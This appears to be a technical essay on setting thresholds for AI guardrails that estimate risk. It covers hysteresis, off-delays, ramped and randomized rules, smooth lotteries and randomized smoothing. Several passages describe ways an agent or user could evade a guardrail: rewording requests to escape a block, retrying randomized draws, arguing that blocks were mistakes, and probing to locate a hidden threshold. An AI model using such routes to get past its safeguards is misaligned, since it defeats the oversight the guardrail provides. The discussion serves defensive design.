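The hard rule reverses its decision six times, the rule with two thresholds only once. If each step has a benefit of 1 and a possible harm of 1,000, blocking a step forgoes 0.05 units. If each reversal loses another 0.5 units, the hard rule loses 3.15 units and the rule with two thresholds loses 0.85, even though it blocks seven steps instead of three.

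*The Irrational Machine* (Howard, 2025) describes the same problem in robots that replan their route at every moment. If two corridors are equally good, a rounding error can make the robot turn back and forth between them while nothing around it has changed. One of Howard's remedies is a margin to switch, so the robot changes its plan only if the new one is better by a set amount.

### How wide the gap must be

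If the risk is constant and no estimate is off by more than e, a gap wider than 2e allows at most one switch. To see why, let p be the risk. The guardrail starts blocking only if an estimate reaches the upper threshold, and since that estimate is at most e too high, p must be at least

upper threshold − e.

It releases only if an estimate falls to the lower threshold, and then p must be at most

lower threshold + e.

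A constant risk p can trigger both blocking and releasing only if the gap between the two thresholds is 2e or less. With a wider gap, the guardrail switches at most once while p stays constant. In the example, the gap is 0.00025, which is wider than 2e (0.0002).

Wong, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Eureka*, prove a more general result for a quantity that changes. Eureka is a system that coordinates AI agents on long research tasks. It can give part of a task to a specialized agent or leave it to a general one, and every change takes time and computation. The system estimates the net value of using the specialized agent, switches to it when the estimate reaches an upper threshold, and switches back when the estimate falls to a lower one. With a gap wider than 2e, the number of switches is at most

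1 + V / (gap − 2e),

where V is the total distance that the true value moves, counting movements both up and down. Every switch after the first requires the true value to move by at least the gap minus 2e, so a limited amount of movement can produce only a limited number of switches.

For a guardrail with e = 0.0002 and a gap of 0.0006, each switch after the first requires the risk to move by at least 0.0002. If the risk changes by at most 0.00001 between checks, switches are at least 20 checks apart. If the risk moves by a total of 0.001 during a task, the guardrail switches at most six times.

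These guarantees hold only if every error in the sequence is within e. If errors exceed e in 0.5% of checks, independently of each other, there is a 63% chance of at least one such error in 200 checks. A single large underestimate can release a dangerous task, and because of hysteresis, the guardrail will continue to allow it until an estimate reaches the upper threshold.

### A minimum time between switches

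Frequent switching can be dangerous in itself. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (Eslami and Yu, 2026) studies AI agents that choose between different controllers for a machine. Two controllers that are each stable alone can make the machine unstable if the agent alternates between them too quickly. In one simulation, each switch could multiply a measure of the machine's deviation by up to 2.2, and the measure shrank by about 46% per second between switches. Their theorem guarantees that the machine recovers if switches are more than about 1.3 seconds apart on average, and in the simulation it became unstable close to that point.

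They prove that hysteresis can enforce such an interval. The agent calculates a score, chooses one controller when the score is h or higher, and chooses the other when it is −h or lower. If the score never changes faster than M per second, consecutive switches are at least

2h / M

seconds apart, because the score has to travel the whole distance between the thresholds. For a guardrail with a gap of 0.0004 and an estimate that changes by at most 0.0001 per hour, the minimum is four hours.

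However, there may be no limit on how fast a guardrail's estimate can change. It can jump when the system receives new information, or when the Predictor draws a different random sample. Designers could instead impose the interval directly, by keeping a task blocked for at least four hours. They shouldn't impose the same wait before blocking a released task again, because its risk could rise sharply a minute after the guardrail released it.

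### Alarms in factories and hospitals

Engineers use two thresholds to stop alarms from chattering, or turning on and off repeatedly while a measurement hovers near its limit. They call the gap between the thresholds a deadband. *OperAItor* (2026) describes a system for running chemical plants with language-model agents, in which a high alarm turns on when the measurement reaches a limit L and clears only when it falls below L − h, where h is the deadband. With a limit of 10 bar and a deadband of 0.5 bar, a pressure alarm turns on at 10 bar and stays on until the pressure falls below 9.5 bar.

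Chattering matters because operators can handle only a limited number of alarms. Naghoosi (2011), in *Alarm Limits, Deadbands and Chattering*, cites an industry standard that one operator can manage at most 300 alarms a day, an average of about two every ten minutes. Adnan (2013), in *Performance Assessment and Systematic Design of Industrial Alarm Systems*, reports that two operators had to deal with 275 alarms in the last ten minutes before the 1994 explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven. Per operator, that is about seventy times the manageable rate. Deadbands can remove repeats of the same alarm, but they do little when a single cause sets off many different alarms.

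Delay timers are another common remedy. An on-delay sounds the alarm only after several readings in a row above the limit, and an off-delay clears it only after several in a row below. Suppose noise puts 5% of normal readings above the limit, independently of each other. Without a timer, the first false alarm comes after 20 readings on average. Requiring three high readings in a row raises that average to about 8,400.

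But the timer slows detection. If a fault puts 90% of readings above the limit, the average time to the alarm rises from 1.1 readings to 3.7. If a milder fault puts only half of them above it, the average rises from 2 readings to 14. The alarm also misses any fault that lasts for only one or two readings. Raising the limit is another way to reduce false alarms, but it makes the alarm miss more mild faults. Adnan proposes a design procedure that balances false alarms, missed alarms and detection delay for both deadbands and timers. Adnan also analyses a more flexible timer that requires, say, three high readings out of four, so that one stray low reading doesn't restart the count.

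Short delays before an alarm sounds can greatly reduce the number of alarms in hospitals. *Classification of Methods to Reduce Clinical Alarm Signals for Remote Patient Monitoring* (2023), a review, reports that a 14-second delay halved false alarms in an intensive care unit and a 19-second delay reduced alarms by 67%. In trauma care data covering 316,688 alarms from 6,701 patients, a 5-second delay would have cut alarms by 49%. For blood oxygen, a 15-second delay would reduce false alarms by 60%, whereas lowering the alarm limit might let more patients become short of oxygen.

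*Fire Now, Fire Later* (2019) applies an on-delay to a predicted probability, which makes it closer to a guardrail. Its system follows a business process event by event and estimates the chance of a bad outcome. It raises an alarm only if the estimate stays above a threshold for a set number of consecutive events. The designers choose this number and the threshold together, because the best threshold may depend on the delay.

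An on-delay is usually wrong for a guardrail. If the guardrail waits for three high estimates before blocking, it allows two actions whose estimated risk is already too high. An off-delay doesn't have this problem, and it can help in cases where a gap between the two thresholds doesn't. In the earlier example of a danger that depends on an unlikely fact, the Predictor's estimate was exactly zero in 37% of runs. Zero is below any lower threshold, so a guardrail with two thresholds would release the action after fewer than three checks on average. If it required five low estimates in a row, the release would take about 240 checks on average. This works only because the errors are independent. If the Predictor consistently underestimates a risk, five low estimates are no better evidence of safety than one.

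### The Red List's five-year rule

Conservationists use a similar rule for threatened species. The Red List of the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) sorts species into categories by extinction risk. *Three decades of classifying threatened species* (Akçakaya, Milner-Gulland and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 2025 the list had assessed 172,620 species and classed 48,646 of them as threatened. IUCN (2024) acknowledges in its guidelines that the boundaries between categories are subjective, because they divide a continuous risk into blocks. A species near a boundary could therefore change category every time someone counted it.

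Under the IUCN guidelines, assessors should move a species to a higher threat category without delay, but may move it to a lower one only if it has met none of the criteria for the higher category for at least five years. Both directions use the same thresholds, so they differ only in this off-delay. After volcanic eruptions destroyed two-thirds of the Montserrat oriole's remaining habitat, IUCN moved the bird straight from Near Threatened to Critically Endangered in 2000. Even if its numbers had recovered the next year, it would have had to wait at least five more years to move to a lower category.

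As an exception, assessors can correct a classification immediately if it was wrong to begin with, but they have to check the species against all the criteria again. A guardrail could use the same exception when a software fault caused a block. It would need strict rules about who can declare a mistake, because otherwise an agent trying to continue would have an incentive to argue that every block was a mistake.

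Fuller Lab's *A good problem to have* reports that only about one assessed species in 1,000 has moved to a lower category because its population really improved. Such moves made up 15% of all genuine category changes between 2007 and 2024. They are probably rare more because species seldom recover than because of the five-year wait before a move down.

Moving a species to a lower-risk category can also affect its actual risk. The woylie, a small Australian marsupial, moved down from endangered in 1996. Its population soon fell by 90%, and in 2008 IUCN listed it as critically endangered. Mongabay's *Study highlights dangers of declaring conservation success too soon* (2025) suggests that conservation efforts had ended too early. Waiting longer before moving a species down may not solve this, because a species can do well for many years while people protect it and decline as soon as they stop.

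A guardrail can make the same mistake if it estimates the current risk of a task it is blocking. For example, if it cuts off an agent's network access, the risk falls because the agent can't reach anything. The guardrail then restores access, and the risk returns. A gap between the thresholds will end this cycle only if the lower threshold is below the risk without access. The guardrail should instead estimate what the risk would be if it released the task, as the Scientist AI guardrail does for answers.

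### When switching is costly

If each reversal causes a loss, two thresholds are better than one even when every estimate is perfect. Suppose stopping or restarting the migration loses 0.5 units, and the migration's risk p will stay the same for the next five steps. Stopping it avoids an expected loss of (p − 0.001) × 1,000 units per step, which over five steps exceeds 0.5 units only if p is above 0.0011. Similarly, restarting it is worthwhile only if p is below 0.0009. Between these values, it is best to leave the migration as it is. If the risk will last for only one step, the thresholds are 0.0015 and 0.0005, because there is less time to make up for the loss from switching.

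In *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty* (1989), the economist Avinash Dixit showed that uncertainty about the future moves the thresholds further apart. In his model, a firm can enter or leave a market while the price of its product varies randomly. Suppose a plant that makes one unit a year costs 200 to open, 100 a year to run and 100 to close, and the interest rate is 5%. If the price were certain never to change, the firm should open the plant at a price above 110, which covers the running cost and 10 in interest on the opening cost. It should close it at a price below 95, where the yearly loss exceeds the 5 in interest on the closing cost.

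But the price may soon move back, and a firm that waits might avoid paying for a change it would regret. It should therefore open only when the price is somewhat above 110 and close only when it is somewhat below 95. Dixit found that the gap between the two prices is significant even when the costs of opening and closing are small.

In *Optimal automation under overdispersed discrete risk*, Cha, Han and colleagues (2026) get a similar result for firms that use automation to limit clustered losses. In their model, a firm that automates during a crisis need not fully reverse the change when conditions return to normal, because adjusting is costly.

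### Placing the thresholds around a safety limit

In the migration example, the upper threshold of 0.0011 is above the original cutoff of 0.001. This is reasonable if the cutoff comes from a cost-benefit analysis, since reversals can be weighed in the same analysis. But if the cutoff is a legal or safety limit, the guardrail would allow actions that it should block. Estimation error makes this worse. With e = 0.0002, a running task with an estimated risk just under 0.0011 could have a true risk of almost 0.0013.

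To respect a fixed limit, the upper threshold needs the same margin as a hard rule, which puts it at t − e. The lower threshold must be more than 2e below that, so below t − 3e. With t = 0.001 and e = 0.0002, the guardrail starts blocking at 0.0008 and releases only below 0.0004. *OperAItor* has a similar arrangement, in which alarm thresholds come before the protective limits that trigger automatic safety systems. Acknowledging an alarm doesn't override those systems.

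This delays releases considerably. If the risk of a blocked task falls to 0.0003, the estimates can be as high as 0.0005, so the guardrail may never release it. Each blocked step then forgoes 0.7 units. The guardrail is certain to release the task only if its risk falls below 0.0002. If e is a third of the cutoff or more, the lower threshold is zero or negative and the guardrail never releases anything. A plain margin has this problem only when e is as large as the cutoff.

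An off-delay can replace part of the gap between the thresholds, but tasks that have become safe then wait longer to be released. Designers can also limit how long a mistaken block lasts. The OPC Foundation's alarm standard for data exchange between industrial systems has a setting that raises an alarm again if it has stayed on too long, to make sure someone deals with the cause. A guardrail could similarly send any task it has blocked for more than a day to a person for review.

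### Unequal treatment and memory

Hysteresis can treat two cases with the same estimated risk differently. With thresholds of 0.0008 for blocking and 0.0004 for releasing, two migrations may both have an estimated risk of 0.0006, but the guardrail allows the one whose last estimate outside this range was low and blocks the one whose last such estimate was high. Under a hard rule, a laboratory could complain that a difference of 0.00002 decided its request, but with hysteresis the current risks may not differ at all.

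The unequal treatment is easy to defend when switching would itself do harm. Stopping a half-finished migration may leave a database unusable, while refusing to start one leaves everything as it was. The unequal treatment is much harder to defend for questions about chemistry. If two users ask the same question and only one gets an answer because an earlier estimate happened to be lower, no harm from switching justifies the difference.

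Hysteresis has no effect on a decision that comes up only once, which is still made by a hard rule. A new request has no previous decision to repeat, so the designers have to choose a starting state. If new requests start as blocked, the guardrail allows only those with estimates at or below the lower threshold, and if they start as allowed, it blocks only those with estimates at or above the upper threshold.

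The rule also requires memory, which the Predictor lacks by design, so the scaffold has to store the last decision for each task. If there is an off-delay, the scaffold has to store either the time of the last block or the number of consecutive low estimates as well. This takes very little ordinary code, and the scaffold never has to pass the records to the Predictor.

Recognizing a repeated task is harder. If the scaffold identifies tasks by their exact wording, an agent can escape a block by rephrasing its request so that it counts as new. If the scaffold groups similar requests together, one alarming request can block many harmless ones. Designers can reduce the first problem by starting every new request in the blocked state, so that rephrasing gains nothing. This default also makes sense when a restart erases the scaffold's records, although it may interrupt tasks that were running safely.

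## Ramped and randomized rules

A ramped rule limits the effect of a small error even on a decision that comes up only once, where hysteresis doesn't help. It uses a band of estimates of width w, always allows actions with estimates below the band and never allows those with estimates above it. Inside the band, the chance of permission falls in a straight line from 1 to 0, so for an estimate q it is

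(top of the band − q) / w.

If the cutoff is 0.001 and the band runs from 0.0008 to 0.0012, its width w is 0.0004. Under the hard rule, a laboratory with an estimated risk of 0.00099 gets help and one with 0.00101 does not. Under the ramp, their chances of getting help are 52.5% and 47.5%.

### How a ramp limits the effect of an error

The Lipschitz constant L of a rule is the most its output can change per unit change in its input. For the ramp, L is 1/w, or 2,500 in this example, so an error of 0.00001 changes the chance of permission by at most 2.5 percentage points. A hard rule has no finite Lipschitz constant, because its output falls from 1 to 0 over an arbitrarily small distance.

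A ramp is equivalent to a hard rule with a random threshold. Suppose the scaffold draws a threshold from the band, with every value equally likely, and allows the action if its estimate is lower. An estimate of 0.0009 passes if the threshold is between 0.0009 and 0.0012, which has a probability of 0.0003/0.0004, or 75%. The ramp gives the same chance. If the estimate then shifts by d, the decision changes only if the threshold lies between the old estimate and the new one, so the probability of a change is at most

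d / w.

This limit holds for every action, but across many evenly spread actions, the expected number of changed decisions is the same as under a hard rule.

Designers could also use a logistic curve, which has no corners. The chance of permission is then

1 / (1 + e^((q − t)/s)),

where s sets the width of the curve. The curve is steepest at the cutoff, where its slope is 1/(4s), so s = 0.0001 gives it the same Lipschitz constant as the ramp. But it never quite reaches 0 or 1. It allows an action with an estimate of 0.0015 about 0.7% of the time, and one with an estimate of 0.002 about once in 22,000 times.

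These tails can be much fatter on the log-odds scale that the Scientist AI guardrail uses. Suppose an action has a benefit of 1, a possible harm of 1,000 and a risk of 0.1. Its odds of harm are about 111 times the odds at the cutoff. If the chance of permission is a logistic curve in the log-odds, centred on the cutoff with no extra steepness, the action has a 1 in 112 chance of permission, whereas a ramp gives it none. Allowing the action loses 99 units on average, so the logistic rule has an expected loss of about 0.9 units.

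### Regret with exact estimates

Suppose that the cutoff equals b/c and that every estimate is exactly right. A hard rule at the cutoff then has no regret, and a ramp has some, because it sometimes blocks a worthwhile action or allows a bad one. If the band is centred on the cutoff, an action with a risk x below the cutoff has a (w/2 − x)/w chance of being blocked, which would lose xc. The expected regret is therefore

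x × (w/2 − x) × c / w.

This expected regret is largest at x = w/4, where it equals wc/16. The same calculation applies above the cutoff. If the band ends at the cutoff instead, the chance of blocking is (w − x)/w, and the largest expected regret is wc/4, at x = w/2. Under a hard rule with a margin of w, regret can reach nearly wc, because the rule always blocks an action that is almost w below the cutoff.

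| Rule | Starts to block at | Always blocks from | Largest regret | With w = 0.0004, c = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard rule at t | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0 | 0 |
| Ramp centred on t | 0.0008 | 0.0012 | wc/16 | 0.025 |
| Ramp ending at t | 0.0006 | 0.001 | wc/4 | 0.1 |
| Hard rule at t − w | 0.0006 | 0.0006 | wc | 0.4 |

No rule with the same Lipschitz constant can guarantee less regret than the centred ramp. Suppose a rule allows an action exactly at the cutoff at most half the time. Its probability of allowing an action can change by at most 1/4 over a distance of w/4, so it blocks an action w/4 below the cutoff at least a quarter of the time and loses at least wc/16. If it allows the action at the cutoff more than half the time, the same argument works for an action w/4 above the cutoff. The logistic curve with the same steepness loses up to about 0.07wc, compared with the ramp's maximum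 of 0.0625wc.

### Keeping the band below a limit

A quarter of the time, the centred ramp allows an action with a risk of 0.0011. If the cutoff comes from costs and benefits, the average loss is only 0.025 units. If the cutoff is a legal limit, allowing the action breaches it every time, so the band should end at or below the cutoff.

A band that ends exactly at the cutoff t blocks every action whose true risk is above t only if the guardrail never underestimates a risk. With t = 0.001 and a band from 0.0006 to 0.001, an action with a true risk of 0.0011 and an estimate of 0.0009 still has a 25% chance of permission. If estimates can be too low by up to e, the band has to end at t − e, just as a hard rule would need a margin of e. With e = 0.0002, a band of the same width runs from 0.0004 to 0.0008.

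Adding the ramp to the margin doesn't necessarily make the worst-case loss much larger. When the estimates are exact, the hard rule at 0.0008 loses up to 0.2 units and this ramp loses up to 0.225. When the estimates can also be too high by 0.0002, both lose up to 0.4, because both always block an action with a risk of 0.0006 and an estimate of 0.0008. The ramp blocks more actions overall, because it sometimes blocks those with estimates between 0.0004 and 0.0008.

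### Smooth lotteries for grants and papers

Several research funders, including the Swiss National Science Foundation and the Health Research Council of New Zealand, have used partial lotteries to decide borderline cases. In the usual design, the funder accepts the best proposals, rejects the weakest and draws lots among those in the middle. This saves reviewers from arguing over tiny differences in quality, but the edges of the middle group are still hard thresholds.

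*Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2026) gives an example with eight proposals and two awards. One proposal wins automatically, and two others each have a 1/2 chance of the remaining award. If one reviewer gives a rejected proposal one more point, it joins the lottery and its chance rises from 0 to 1/3.

To fix this, they require the selection rule to be smooth. Suppose a funder selects k of n candidates, and each candidate has r review scores between 0 and 1. A selection rule is L-smooth if the changes in all candidates' chances of selection, counting both gains and losses, add up to at most L times the total change in the scores. With L = 1, raising one score by 0.1 can change the candidates' chances by at most 0.1 in total.

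The Clipped Linear Lottery meets this requirement with a ramp whose position depends on the competition:

- It computes a quality score for each candidate, such as the average of the reviews, and multiplies it by a fixed slope.
- It adds the same number to every result, then raises anything below 0 to 0 and lowers anything above 1 to 1. It picks the added number so that the results sum to k.
- It treats the results as chances of selection and draws exactly k candidates with those chances.

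In one example, two of four candidates win. The rule multiplies a candidate's quality score by 2 and subtracts 0.6, so candidates with scores of 0.4 and 0.7 have chances of 0.2 and 0.8. The weakest candidate has no chance and the strongest is certain to win.

For average scores, the slope is Lr/2. Raising one score by 0.1 raises the candidate's average by 0.1/r, and so raises the candidate's chance by at most 0.05L. The slope includes a division by 2 because the number of places is fixed. If one candidate's chance rises by 5 percentage points, the others must lose 5 points between them, for a total change of 10.

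Smoothness means that some places go to candidates with lower scores. Goldberg and colleagues measure regret as the total quality lost compared with always taking the top k. For average scores, they prove that the lottery's regret is at most

k(1 − k/n) / (2Lr).

They also prove that, unless L is very small, no L-smooth rule can guarantee a loss below (1 − k/n) times this amount. With 100 candidates, 10 places, five reviews per candidate and L = 1, the lottery loses at most 0.9 units of quality out of a possible 10, and no equally smooth rule can guarantee a loss below 0.81.

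The proof of the lower bound starts with candidates who all have scores of zero. In this example, the ten candidates with the lowest chances can share at most one expected place. If every review of those ten then rises by 0.18, they become the only candidates of any value. The scores have changed by 10 × 5 × 0.18 = 9 in total, so the chances can change by at most 9, and at most half of that can be gains. The ten best candidates therefore get at most 5.5 places between them. At least 4.5 places go to candidates with a quality of zero, which loses at least 4.5 × 0.18 = 0.81.

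Requiring strict smoothness limits how much the rule can favor better-reviewed candidates. If L = 1/r, the selection chances are about as smooth as the average score, and the slope is only 1/2. A candidate with perfect reviews then has a chance of selection at most 50 percentage points higher than one with the worst possible reviews, and the regret bound is half of what choosing entirely at random could lose. However, this regret is calculated as if the review scores were the true measure of quality. If small differences between scores are mostly noise, the real loss is probably smaller.

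### Differential privacy and softmax

Differential privacy, a standard way to stop an algorithm's output from revealing much about one person's data, is a possible alternative. It requires that changing one entry in the data multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε. A drawback is that this limit is the same whether the entry changes a lot or hardly at all.

Goldberg and colleagues illustrate the problem with a rule that uses only one review score. If the score is below 0.5, the rule favours one group of candidates, and otherwise it favours another. With ε = 1, the favoured group wins about 73% of the time and the other about 27%. The rule satisfies the privacy definition, yet moving the score from 0.499 to 0.501 changes each group's chance of winning by 46 percentage points. A guardrail that allowed each action with 73% probability below the cutoff and 27% above it would also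 satisfy the definition, but it would still jump at the cutoff and would let through more than a quarter of the most dangerous actions.

A variant called metric differential privacy scales the limit with the size of the change, which does ensure smoothness. It restricts both each candidate's own chance and which combinations of candidates can win together. Using its general guarantee to make a lottery smooth increases worst-case regret by a factor that grows as k × log(n/k).

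Softmax, a stronger competitor, fills one place at a time, with chances proportional to e^(quality/τ), where a higher τ makes the choice more random. With two options, to allow or to block, it produces the logistic curve. For 100 candidates and 10 places, as in the example above, softmax's regret has a proven upper bound of about 6.8, compared with 0.9 for the Clipped Linear Lottery at the same smoothness. The true gap may be narrower, since softmax's regret could be below its bound, but the Clipped Linear Lottery also had lower regret at every level of smoothness in tests on real reviews. Softmax also gives even the worst candidate some chance of a place.

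### Tests on real reviews

Goldberg and colleagues tested two lotteries: the Swiss National Science Foundation's procedure and MERIT, their own earlier design. Both use a range of plausible quality for each candidate to decide when to use a lottery. The researchers used review scores from the foundation and from two major machine learning conferences, ICLR 2025 and NeurIPS 2024. For the conferences, they simulated choosing which accepted papers to feature as talks. They tried every one-point change to a single review and recorded the largest resulting change in any candidate's chance of selection.

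| Data | Candidates | MERIT | Swiss procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2025 | 3,710 | 0.31 | 0.53 |
| NeurIPS 2024 | 4,034 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| Swiss foundation | 353 | 0.47 | 0.92 |

These figures are for selecting 10% of the candidates. On the conferences' ten-point scale, a Clipped Linear Lottery with L = 1 would keep the change below 0.06. MERIT's results were erratic at other selection rates. When it selected a third of the candidates, the largest change was 0.001 on the ICLR data and 0.85 on the NeurIPS data. When it selected half of the NeurIPS papers, changing one review score by one point could shift about 100 of roughly 2,000 expected places from some papers to others.

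These are worst cases, so most one-point changes would have had smaller effects. Some instability is also needed for MERIT's guarantee that it never selects a candidate while rejecting another whose whole range is higher. When the ranges are very narrow, this guarantee forces a strict ranking, so a tiny change can swap the lowest-ranked winner with the highest-ranked loser. Goldberg and colleagues show that the Clipped Linear Lottery meets the same requirement automatically if the ranges are wide enough compared with its band.

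### Guardrails without a fixed number of places

A guardrail has no fixed number of actions to allow, and it shouldn't have one. If it had to allow 10 of every 100 actions, it would allow 10 even when all 100 were dangerous. Without this constraint, the band can stay fixed, and a change in one action's estimate affects only that action. The slope can also equal L, without the division by 2. The gap between the best known rule and the lower bound closes too, because the centred ramp's regret of wc/16 is the lowest that any rule with L = 1/w can guarantee.

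### Retries and fixed draws

The most obvious weakness of a randomized rule is that an agent can try again. If the scaffold makes a new draw each time, an action with a 10% chance of permission has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9^20) of being permitted at least once in 20 tries. New draws also make decisions less consistent. In the middle of the band, two checks with the same estimate disagree half the time, but would always agree under a hard rule.

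The remedy is to draw one threshold for each case and reuse it on every try. The scaffold can store the threshold or compute it from the case's identifier and a secret key. Twenty tries with the same estimate then have the same 10% chance of getting through as one try. If the estimate varies between tries, the lowest estimate determines the outcome. With a band of width 0.0004 and estimates that can fall up to 0.0001 below the original, the chance of getting through rises from 10% to at most 35%.

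A fixed draw is also easier to audit, because an auditor who has the key can recompute each threshold and check that the scaffold applied it. Bengio and colleagues require every selection step in the scaffold to follow explicit, audited criteria.

Computer scientists use shared random draws to make machine learning results repeatable. In *Reproducibility in Learning*, Impagliazzo, Lei and colleagues (2022) call an algorithm reproducible if two runs that use the same random draws, on different samples from the same source, almost always give the same output. To make an estimated probability reproducible, they divide the scale into equal intervals, shift all the boundaries by the same random amount, and round the estimate to the middle of its interval. Two runs give different results only if a boundary falls between their estimates. The probability of this is at most the distance between the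 estimates divided by the interval width, as with the random threshold. They also use a random cutoff to find every item that makes up more than a given share of the data.

Each run must use the same random draw. *On the Computational Landscape of Replicable Learning* (2024) calls this crucial and notes that researchers can do it simply by sharing a random seed, the number that starts a random number generator. *Replicability and stability in learning* (Chase, Moran and Yehudayoff, 2023) proves that reproducible algorithms have to be randomized except in trivial cases. It also shows that for many learning tasks, runs that make separate draws can't agree with a probability close to 1. Some case will always be close to the fixed boundary of a deterministic rule, but any given case is probably far from a random boundary.

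Impagliazzo and colleagues prove that the number of samples needed for this kind of consistency grows with the inverse square of the permitted chance of disagreement, so reducing that chance from 10% to 1% takes about 100 times as many. The Predictor's random sampling scales the same way. In the earlier example of a danger that depends on an unlikely fact, the risk was exactly 0.001, and averages over 10,000 draws had a standard deviation of 0.0001. Under a hard rule, two runs of 10,000 draws disagree about half the time. With a shared threshold drawn from the band between 0.0008 and 0.0012, they disagree a little over a quarter of the time, and reducing this to 5% takes about 315,000 draws per run.

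Designers also have to decide which cases share a draw. The algorithms in *Approximate Replicability in Learning* (2025) use a separate shared draw for every possible input. In a guardrail, this would give an agent a new chance every time it reworded its request. Starting every new request as blocked, as under hysteresis, wouldn't help. The scaffold could instead use one threshold for each user and type of harm, so that rewording gains nothing. But the user could then locate the threshold by trial and error, to within a thousandth of the band's width after about ten well-chosen requests. From then on, the user would face a hard rule with a known cutoff.

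### Reasons for and against randomizing

Even with a ramp, each decision is all or nothing. The laboratories with chances of 52.5% and 47.5% had nearly equal prospects, but if they have separate draws, only one of them gets help about half the time. If they share a threshold, their outcomes differ only when it falls between 0.00099 and 0.00101, which has a 5% probability. In those cases, the unsuccessful laboratory has the same complaint as under a hard rule, although nobody chose the threshold to exclude it.

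Bayesian decision theory gives no reason to randomize at all. If an action has a risk of p and the guardrail allows it with probability g, the expected value is

g × (t − p) × c.

This is highest at g = 1 when p is below t, and at g = 0 when p is above t. A designer who trusts the estimate and cares only about expected value should therefore use a hard rule.

Randomizing can reduce the worst-case regret. Suppose the estimate is 0.001 and the true risk could be anywhere from 0.0008 to 0.0012. Allowing the action could lose 0.2 units compared with the best decision, and so could blocking it. Allowing it half the time loses at most 0.1 units on average, wherever the true risk lies in that range. More generally, if estimates can be off by up to e in either direction, a hard rule at the cutoff can lose up to ec, while a centred ramp of width 2e loses at most ec/2 on average. For each estimate,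 this ramp makes the largest expected loss from wrongly allowing the action equal to the largest expected loss from wrongly blocking it, so no other probability of allowing it would give a smaller worst-case expected loss.

This advantage depends on judging rules by regret. Γ-maximin ranks them by their lowest expected value, and mixing an action with abstaining never does better on that measure than the better of the two alone. If the lowest expected value of acting is −0.2, allowing the action half the time gives −0.1, which is still worse than the zero from blocking it. The advantage also disappears if an adversary can see the random draw before choosing which action to propose.

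Statistical tests raise a similar disagreement. Suppose a test of whether a coin is fair may wrongly reject fairness at most 5% of the time. Rejecting after nine or ten heads in ten tosses gives an error rate of 1.1%, and rejecting after eight or more gives 5.5%. To use the full 5%, the test can always reject after nine or ten heads and reject at random 89% of the time after eight. This test is better at detecting biased coins than the one with the 1.1% error rate, but few statisticians use such tests.

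### Ramping the response

A guardrail can often vary how much of an activity it permits instead of the probability of permitting it. If the ramp gives a software patch a value of 0.5, the company can deploy it on half of its servers instead of tossing a coin to decide whether to deploy it on all of them. If benefit and harm are both proportional to the number of servers, the two methods have the same expected value, but with partial deployment, two companies with nearly equal risks also get nearly equal treatment.

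Partial deployment can be better than full deployment or blocking if the first servers bring more of the benefit. In the earlier example, deploying the patch on the 20% of servers that needed it most gave 40% of the benefit and capped the loss at 200 units. With a full benefit of 1 unit and a full loss of 1,000, full deployment is best for risks below 0.00075, limited deployment for risks between 0.00075 and 0.002, and blocking for risks above 0.002. The response still changes abruptly at these two cutoffs, but the options on either side of each cutoff have equal value there, so a small error loses little. At the original cutoff of 0.001, limited deployment is worth 0.2 units, while full deployment and blocking are worth nothing.

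Partial deployment can also be worse than either extreme if the harm doesn't shrink as fewer servers are used. Suppose a fault on any server would expose the whole customer database. At a risk of 0.0009, full deployment brings 1 unit of benefit and an expected loss of 0.9, so it is worth 0.1 units. Deployment on three quarters of the servers brings 0.75 units of benefit, but if the expected loss is still 0.9, it is worth −0.15, which is worse than both blocking and full deployment.

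Narrower permissions are another kind of graded response. As the estimated risk of a database migration rises, the guardrail could first require a backup, then remove the agent's permission to delete files, and finally allow the migration only on a copy. Each restricted version is a different action, so the guardrail has to estimate its risk separately instead of assuming that the restriction makes it safe. With only a few levels, a hard threshold separates each level from the next. A small error in the risk estimate can then move the response by one level, but only an error larger than the bands in between can turn full permission into a complete block.

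Graded responses are harder to apply to an AI's answers. The Scientist AI guardrail can trigger a safe fallback when it withholds an answer, but it has no level between releasing and withholding. Designers could add one, such as a general explanation of how a toxin works without quantities or steps. But a partial answer may be useless to an honest chemist, and a malicious user may be able to combine several into a full recipe. Other fallbacks, such as asking a person or using a weaker model, have their own drawbacks.

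### Randomized smoothing

A ramp limits the effect of a change in the estimate, but the estimate itself may be unstable. If changing one word in a request moves the estimated risk from 0.0005 to 0.002, a ramp between 0.0008 and 0.0012 switches from always allowing the request to always blocking it. Randomized smoothing makes the estimate steadier by averaging it over many slightly altered copies of the input.

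Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, developed the standard version for image classifiers. Attackers can often make a classifier mistake one object for another by changing the pixels so slightly that people don't notice. The smoothed classifier adds random noise with a standard deviation of σ to every pixel, classifies many noisy copies and returns the most common answer. If there are two possible answers and the classifier gives the more common one with probability p, no change to the image smaller than

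σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the smoothed answer. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For p = 0.9 it is about 1.28, so with σ = 0.5 the answer is safe from any change smaller than 0.64. The size of a change here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixels.

For a guardrail, smoothing the estimate is more useful than smoothing the decision. Cohen and colleagues mention a more general result about the average of any function with values between 0 and 1, such as an estimated probability of harm. Applying Φ⁻¹ to this average gives a function with a Lipschitz constant of 1/σ. Suppose the smoothed estimate is 0.001, which is 3.09 standard deviations below the middle of the normal curve. If the input changes by a tenth of σ, the estimate must stay between 2.99 and 3.19 standard deviations below the middle, or between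 about 0.0007 and 0.0014. This change could still carry the estimate across a band of width 0.0004. A change of a hundredth of σ moves the estimate by at most about 0.000034, so the ramp changes the chance of permission by less than 9 percentage points.

The guarantee assumes an exact average, but in practice the average is estimated from a finite sample. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies to certify each image, which took 110 seconds for the large images in ImageNet, a standard test set. With σ = 0.25, the smoothed classifier was right and provably stable against changes of up to 0.5 for 49% of the images, and its ordinary accuracy was 67%. For changes of up to 3, they needed σ = 1, and these figures fell to 12% and 44%. A prediction without a certificate needs far fewer copies. With 100 copies, the classifier abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close, and with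 10,000 it abstained on 1%. An attacker can make abstentions much more common by choosing images with nearly tied votes.

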